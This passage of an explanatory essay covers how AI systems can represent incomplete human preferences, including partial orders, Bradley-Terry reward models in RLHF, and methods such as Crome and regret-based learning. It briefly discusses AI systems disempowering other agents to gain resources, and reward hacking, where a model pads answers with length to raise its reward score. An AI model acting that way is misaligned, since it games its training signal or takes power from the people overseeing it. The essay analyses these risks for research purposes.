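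Eckersley prefers an objective that is sometimes undecided, and one of the two forms he offers is a partial order. He proves that if a set of conditions produces a cycle, as Arrhenius's conditions do, leaving just one comparison unranked is never enough to break it. If the system left only K and F unranked, it would still hold that F is at least as good as G, G is at least as good as H, H is better than J, and J is at least as good as K. Transitivity would then rank F above K. The critical-range rule leaves two comparisons unranked, which is the smallest number possible.

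The other form gives each complete ordering a probability of being correct. Every complete ordering breaks at least one condition in the circle, so the conditions' probabilities of being broken must add up to at least 1. With five conditions, at least one must have a 20% or higher chance of being broken. The five rules in the table each break a different condition, so if each rule has a probability of 20%, each condition has exactly a 20% chance of being broken. Few people would give "all populations are equally good" that much credence, so the 20% minimum is a poor guide to what anyone should believe.

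Probabilities make it easier to act, but they can bring back the problem they were meant to solve. If each of the five rules has a probability of 20%, and we count a tie as half, as Eckersley does, then F is more likely than not to be better than G, G than H, H than J, J than K, and K than F. A system that compared two options at a time and chose the one more likely to be better would keep cycling through them. It could instead average the five rules' scores, but the average is again a single complete objective, so it must break one of the conditions.

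Eckersley suggests several ways to act on a partial order, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better option, but says none is ideal. When probabilities are available, he suggests taking the option most likely to be best if it leads by some margin, and otherwise asking for supervision. Asking helps less when the supervisor is also torn, and Eckersley describes gaps in the ordering both as conflicts between values and as comparisons nobody can know with certainty.

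His argument has had some influence on later writing about AI, such as *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which quotes his account of the conflicting principles at length alongside Arrhenius's theorem. The philosophical work suggests a stronger reply to him than any that depends on AI. Arrhenius's conditions already allow for incomplete orderings, so dropping completeness doesn't satisfy them. A system with a partial order still fails to make some comparisons that the conditions require, although it doesn't make contrary ones. That is an advantage if the system can wait for advice, but a hospital with one free bed can't wait, and whatever it does by default will favour one patient over another.

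Eckersley ends with two conjectures. The first is that powerful agents whose objectives are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower other agents. The second is that agents with uncertain objectives won't do so unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. He compares the first kind of agent with totalitarian movements that were sure they knew what was best.

The second conjecture is doubtful. People worry about AI systems seeking power because power is useful for almost any goal. Suppose a system has a set of utility functions that covers every critical level from 0 to 40. Creating people at welfare 20 is better according to some of these functions and worse according to others, but whichever function is right, the system can do more to raise that function's value if it controls more resources. If other agents prevent it from gaining that control, disempowering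 them may score higher than leaving them alone on every function, and an ordering that requires unanimity would then rank disempowering them higher.

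## Learning an ordering from human comparisons

The judgements discussed so far, from "more health is better" to Arrhenius's five conditions, were already stated. A system that learns what people value has to collect judgements, usually by asking people which of two things they prefer and storing the answers as training data. Asking and storing can each lose part of what a person thinks, or add a ranking the person never made.

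### Short questions

People have few of their preferences in mind at any moment. Someone explaining an idea to a friend isn't thinking about music, but a question about music would bring their tastes to mind. Armstrong's method for collecting partial preferences, described in *One-step hypothetical preferences*, therefore relies on what a person would think if prompted. The prompt could be a question, an email or something on television, as long as it is short and leads the person to imagine a situation and judge it. The person doesn't have to answer aloud. Each prompt must also be the first in some period, such as a week, so that the AI system has little chance to change the person's values while measuring them.

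No one can receive thousands of first prompts in the same week, so the system has to estimate most of the reactions. In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) expects someone's attitude to a violin to change after one or two questions, which would taint any later answers. A commenter asked whether the original answers might be the tainted ones. This worry is reasonable because a first reaction may be badly informed even if the system hasn't influenced it.

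A "one-step" hypothetical raises an issue the person has never considered, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if someone discovered a surviving tribe. Armstrong expects the answers to contradict each other, depending on wording and timing, more often than answers to everyday questions. When a reader asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to make a choice, Armstrong replied that they do a bit of both. A forced choice fills a gap in the person's ordering, but the data look the same as if the ranking had already existed. Armstrong also thinks the pattern of contradictions is informative. To use that pattern, a system would need to keep the separate answers, because an average hides it.

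Another reader pointed out that someone may prefer an apple to an orange today and an orange to an apple tomorrow. These preferences are consistent if they depend on what the person ate the day before, and a conditional preference network could represent that dependence. But if a dataset records only the two fruits and not what the person ate before, the two labels cancel out.

Some answers also combine several judgements. Armstrong imagines that ten firefighters could enter the burning Notre-Dame to save a relic said to be part of the True Cross, with a 10% chance that all ten would die. He considers the relic's history, the people who would enjoy seeing it, the wishes of believers, and the firefighters' youth and acceptance of risk. He treats a 10% chance of ten deaths as similar to one certain death, and decides that they shouldn't go in. He would change his mind if the risk were lower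 or the relic more valuable. In his terms, this answer is a collection of partial preferences rather than a single one, combined through reasoning about what to consider and what to ignore.

Someone else might answer at once that no object is worth a human life. That person and Armstrong both say "no", so their answers get the same label. If the risk fell to 0.1%, Armstrong might say "yes" while the other person would still say "no". The label doesn't record how each of them weighs lives against relics, which a system would need to know to predict their next answers.

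### One score for every answer

Developers of language models collect comparisons on a large scale for reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and a program called a reward model learns to give each answer a score. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the standard way to build a reward model comes from the Bradley-Terry model of preference:

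P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. When two answers have equal scores, annotators choose each half the time. They choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 88% of the time when it is 2. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

Like any single utility function, these scores rank or tie every pair of answers, including pairs that nobody has compared. If annotators choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the model predicts that they would choose A over C 88% of the time.

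The model also places two outcomes further apart the more people agree on which is better. Almost everyone would choose $101 over $100, so the model puts a large gap between them, whereas Armstrong's least-squares method would put a small one.

If half of 100 annotators choose A and half choose B, the model gives A and B the same score. At least three situations could produce this split, and a small improvement to A would help to separate them:

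| Reason for the 50–50 split | Likely votes for the improved A against B |
|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | nearly all |
| Half clearly prefer A and half clearly prefer B | about half |
| Nobody can rank A and B | about half |

In the second and third cases, no set of scores fits the votes. Suppose 90 of the 100 annotators choose the improved A over the original, while both versions split the votes evenly with B. The best-fitting scores are about 0.58 for the improved A, 0 for B and −0.58 for the original. The model predicts that 64% of people would choose the improved A over B and 64% would choose B over the original, although the annotators were evenly split on both comparisons. The fitting procedure places B between the two versions because it has to give B a score.

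An "I have no preference" button doesn't solve this if the program treats the answer as half a vote for each side. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes this format, in which a preference for the first option is (1, 0) and no preference is (0.5, 0.5). Two annotators who press the button have the same effect on training as two who disagree completely. Benavoli and colleagues showed that forced choices between incomparable answers can look like random errors, while this format makes incomparable answers look like ties.

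### Answers that differ in many ways

An annotator rarely sees two answers that differ in only one respect. One may be more accurate, but also longer, friendlier and better formatted. The annotator weighs these differences together and makes a single choice, so a reward model has to infer which ones mattered from correlations across many pairs. If accurate answers in the data also tend to be longer, the reward model can learn to reward length. A language model trained with that reward model can then raise its score by writing more without becoming more accurate, which is an example of reward hacking.

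Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, try to fix this by adding other-things-equal comparisons to the training data. Their method, Crome, works as follows:

1. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse, while trying to leave everything else alone. Crome labels the version with more of that quality as the better one.
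3. It takes pairs of answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is now any use, so Crome labels each pair a tie. This teaches the reward model to ignore differences in style when neither answer has relevant content.
4. It keeps the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure, and adds them to the human comparisons.

They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is supposed to be better. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model built from Gemma-2-9B ranked correctly. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs.

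| Type of question | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| Difficult chat | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| Safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| Reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| Average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |

These models read both answers together, so their preferences could form a cycle, but their output still favors one answer in every pair. In a Bradley-Terry version, Crome raised the average from 79.1% to 85.5%, although it scored 65.8% on difficult chat, below RRM's 69.2%. Crome also did better than RRM on 21 of 23 types of harmless change, such as paraphrasing an answer or adding irrelevant text.

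Srivastava and colleagues then used each reward model to pick the best of several answers, and had GPT-4 judge between the picks. With four answers to choose from, Crome's pick beat the ordinary model's 28% of the time and lost 14% of the time. With 32 answers, it won 45% and lost 22%. In both cases, Crome won about two thirds of the contests that weren't ties. The margin grew because there were fewer ties, so it doesn't show that Crome's advantage increases with more answers, though Srivastava and colleagues present it as a sign of robustness.

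The edited pairs are only approximately other-things-equal comparisons. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that an edit can shift other attributes. For example, making an answer clearer may also change its length. The tie-labelled pairs help because they include the edited answers with all their accidental differences. Every version of Crome with tie labels did better than a version without them. The supporting theory assumes perfect edits. It also assumes that the qualities that matter never affect the irrelevant ones, but in real text clarity affects length.

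Even perfect edits wouldn't show how much clarity a gain in accuracy is worth. That would still have to come from the original human comparisons, in which everything varies at once. What counts as relevant also depends on the language model's list of qualities. Some people prefer short answers, and a method that treats length as irrelevant removes that preference along with the bias.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes CausalRM, a method that splits the reward model's representation of an answer into a part that should affect the score and a part that shouldn't. To test for length bias, the study grouped the preferred answers to mathematical problems by length and averaged the scores in each group. CausalRM's averages varied little between groups, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and it was substantially less sensitive to length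 than strong baselines. The study also tested whether the reward model learns to favour answers that agree with the user over truthful ones.

The length test compares long and short answers from the same dataset, which usually differ in other ways too. If the longer answers happened to be slightly worse, the average score could stay flat across lengths even if length itself were rewarded. Lengthening an answer without changing its content would be a stronger and more direct test.

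### What behaviour leaves open

Better-designed comparisons can separate accuracy from length, but they can't show how people's choices relate to what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* by modelling a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function describes what the person wants. The planner turns those wants into behaviour, including any mistakes, and an observer sees only that behaviour.

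Suppose a man takes the stairs every morning. At least three explanations fit:

- He wants to take the stairs, and does what he wants.
- He wants to avoid the stairs, and always does the opposite of what he wants.
- He wants nothing, and takes the stairs from habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits every pattern of behaviour if we choose the right planner. More observation doesn't help, since their result already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. They also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a system does on the person's behalf, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

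Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual response, preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't help either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A program that generates the man's behaviour needs only a few extra instructions to produce any of the three explanations above. A sensible account of a person also has to identify which of their actions are mistakes, which should make it longer. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves behaviour unchanged and hardly affects the program's length, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's ordering from its reverse.

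A critic replied that this argument would also undermine physics. We could replace a starting state and simple laws with an empty starting state and a single law that lists everything that ever happens, but few physicists would conclude that simplicity is a useless guide. The critic added that because a person's behaviour is complicated, a sensible explanation of a person could be very long and still be the shortest available.

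Armstrong accepted that the argument about the length of sensible explanations was less rigorous than the rest. He said that two bits of information would rule out the odd explanations in the original proof, but that others almost as odd would replace them. His stronger answer was to repeat the point about reversal. Sensible explanations might be among the simplest, as the critic had shown, but "pursues these goals" and "works against the opposite goals" would still be about equally simple.

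In practice, we can rule out the reversed ordering by assuming that people usually do prefer what they say they prefer. Few people would dispute this assumption about behavior, but observation alone can't establish it. The Bradley-Terry model relies on the much stronger assumption that people's errors are random and become rarer as the gap between two options grows.

If people systematically depart from this pattern, a reward model can confuse how they choose with what they value. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated people judging a robot that moves through crowds. Some of the simulated people ranked the robot's actions by expected utility. Others overweighted rare events and felt losses more strongly than gains, as in cumulative prospect theory, a well-known psychological model. They could treat a 1% chance of a collision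 as if it were 6% or more. A learner that assumes expected utility may account for their caution by overestimating how bad they think collisions are.

Tung and colleagues compared that learner with one that estimated attitudes to risk separately. The second learner chose better actions for the risk-sensitive people, while the first did better for those who ranked actions by expected utility. The study is preliminary and includes no real people, but it suggests that a more flexible model isn't automatically safer, because it needs more data when the simpler model's assumption is right.

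### Comparing short clips of behaviour

Similar problems arise when people compare short clips of a robot or program at work. Researchers usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. Knox and colleagues prove that under this assumption, even unlimited comparisons may not be enough to find a reward function that leads to the right behaviour, and they give three situations in which this happens.

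Suppose a safe move always earns 0, while a risky move earns a prize or loses 10, with equal probability. The risky move is better on average if the prize is 11 and worse if it is 9. But in both cases, a person comparing clips of the outcomes ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss. Perfectly consistent answers give the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them, so they can't show whether the gamble is worthwhile. The Bradley-Terry model can estimate distances only because people are inconsistent, and it places two options close together when people often reverse their ranking of them.

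Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a goal, and the task ends when it gets there. Adding 2 points to every step turns the penalty into a reward of 1, so the robot should avoid the goal and keep walking. But two clips of equal length gain the same number of points, so people's comparisons of them don't change.

When each clip has only one step, the comparisons contain no information about how much less a later reward is worth than an immediate one. The best-known language-model applications use one-step clips, with a whole answer as the single step.

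Knox and colleagues suggest that people instead judge how far each step falls short of the best available one, which they call regret. For example, one clip might show a car speeding towards a wall, and another a car that scrapes the wall but avoids a crash. The first clip has the higher partial return because the crash hasn't happened yet, but most people would prefer the second, as the regret model predicts. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to find a reward function that is maximised by the right behaviour. When they collected people's judgements about a simulated delivery vehicle, the regret model predicted those judgements better than the partial return model did, and led to behaviour that matched people's preferences more closely.

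However, the regret model assumes people know which steps are best. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot searching for treasure on a grid. A person wrongly believes that a robot that leaves the grid on the left will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, so they prefer the clip in which it moves left. A learner that knows the real layout and assumes the person does too will conclude that the person values the left edge for its own sake.

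Marklund and Van Roy start with the reward within the clip and add the person's own estimate of what will happen next. In the treasure example, the learner can then attribute the preference for moving left to a mistaken forecast and still recover the goal of reaching the treasure. They prove that goals can be separated from forecasts in this way for a general class of preferences, even when the forecasts are wrong. They take as an axiom that a single reward function represents the person's preferences over possible futures, so their proof shows how to recover a complete ordering from someone who has one but is not evidence that people have such orderings.

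### Learning without filling the gaps

A learner can also leave a pair unranked when the data don't determine its order. *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (2022) starts with a few comparisons and considers every utility function of a chosen form that fits them. It applies the unanimity rule to this set, so pairs on which the functions disagree stay incomparable. A linear program can check each pair in polynomial time without listing the functions.

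In the grid of health and wealth, one answer can settle many trade-offs. Suppose we assume that a person ranks outcomes by a weighted average, but know nothing about the weights. If they tell us that (1,3) is better than (2,1), the weight on health must be less than 2/3. With any such weight, two extra levels of wealth outweigh one extra level of health, so the answer settles 9 of the 36 trade-offs. It settles this many because a weighted average assumes a constant exchange rate between health and wealth. If the rate could change from one part of the grid to another, the same answer would settle far fewer.

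Gaps of this kind reflect what the learner doesn't know, and further questions may close them. Other methods try to learn gaps in the person's own preferences by letting people choose several acceptable options from a menu instead of only one. Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Learning Choice Functions via Pareto-Embeddings*, train a program to give each option several utilities, so that the acceptable options are those that no other option on the menu dominates. They showed that the method was feasible on a suite of benchmark datasets.

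For example, someone choosing a laptop may accept both a fast, heavy one and a slow, light one, but reject a third that is slower and heavier than the first. We can explain these choices with two utilities, one for speed and one for weight, without assuming how much extra weight a gain in speed is worth.

*Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (2023) uses a similar approach and gives two reasons why someone might accept both laptops. The person may care about several things that conflict, or information about a single underlying utility may be missing. The method represents both cases with several utilities. That works for predicting which laptops people will accept, but a learner has to distinguish the two cases to decide whether to ask more questions. Benavoli and colleagues recovered two hidden utilities from artificial choices, but this doesn't show whether the cases can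 be distinguished, because the test was built with two utilities.

A program that learns several objectives can still rank everything. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) give each value, such as achievement or benevolence, its own reward. They ask each person which of two courses of behaviour is better overall and which better serves each value. Their algorithm then sorts people into groups and gives each group one set of weights and a matching policy.

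Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use two main measures to judge the groups. Representativeness is the average share of comparisons on which a group's ordering agrees with its members. Conciseness is how much the two most similar groups differ, so a high value means that no group is redundant. If half the people prefer A to B and half prefer B to A, any single strict ranking is wrong for half of them, but two groups with opposite rankings can match everyone. The method therefore records a disagreement that the Bradley-Terry model would turn into a tie. They compared it with an existing algorithm and other baselines in two simulated environments.

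Within a group, however, the fixed weights rank every pair of options, even though separate rewards alone could leave some pairs unranked. The method also assumes that each person has a complete ordering, and records 0.5 when someone is indifferent. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) describes incommensurability as a relation between options, not between objectives. Someone can therefore care about both achievement and benevolence and still be able to rank every option.

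Models with ties change the set of possible answers instead. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) uses a generalised Bradley-Terry model in which annotators can call two answers equal. In the classic version of that model, which dates from the 1960s, a number θ of at least 1 controls how common ties are:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + θ × e^r(B))

The same formula with A and B swapped gives the probability that B wins, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. If θ is 2 and the scores are equal, all three results have probability 1/3. If A's score is 2 higher, A wins 79% of the time, B wins 6% and they tie 15%. A tie is therefore a sign that two answers have similar scores.

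Modelling ties suits indifference but not incomparability. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants tended to answer "don't know" about very different gambles, and a model that counted those answers as ties would rate the gambles as close in value. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* reports benefits from modelling ties, but acknowledges that it lacked real preference data in which people had marked ties. Collecting such data is slow and expensive, and a dataset that also separated "equal" from "can't rank" would probably cost more.

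### Preferences or standards

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object to the whole approach in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that preferences leave out much of the meaning of human values, and that utility functions fail to account for values that may be incommensurable. They also deny that rationality requires people or AI systems to maximise expected utility, and point out that expected utility theory provides no test of which preferences are acceptable. They propose that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

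The Notre-Dame example supports the first of these complaints, since two people can give the same answer for reasons that lead to different answers later. A standard can also exclude preferences that nobody should satisfy, such as a user's wish to harm someone. But standards can conflict too, and an assistant may have to choose between being frank and being kind. Its developers will also probably train it on somebody's judgement of which answer meets the standard better, which would bring back much of the trouble with comparisons. The standard would still narrow the question, because an annotator asked "Which answer is more honest?" has fewer unstated trade-offs to make than one asked "Which answer is better?"

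The case for a single reward is mostly practical. A system has to produce one answer, and it can always use a single score to choose one. Most reinforcement learning methods also need a single number to maximise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the Bradley-Terry model as a useful approximation that often works well, and Crome's results show that developers can improve a reward model considerably without giving up complete rankings. A developer can accept all this without believing that people have complete preferences, by treating the reward as one completion of an incomplete ordering, chosen for practical reasons.

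For many everyday requests, that does little harm. If a user can't rank two possible opening lines for a wedding speech, either will do, so it hardly matters if a reward model slightly favours one. The harm is greater when the system uses the same invented ranking to decide many cases, or to decide one that the person would have wanted to think about. A developer could reduce this harm by using the single score to choose and a set of compatible utility functions to decide when to ask. On the grid, after the one answer about (1,3) and (2,1), the system could act on the 9 trade-offs that the answer settles and ask about the other 27 when they come up.
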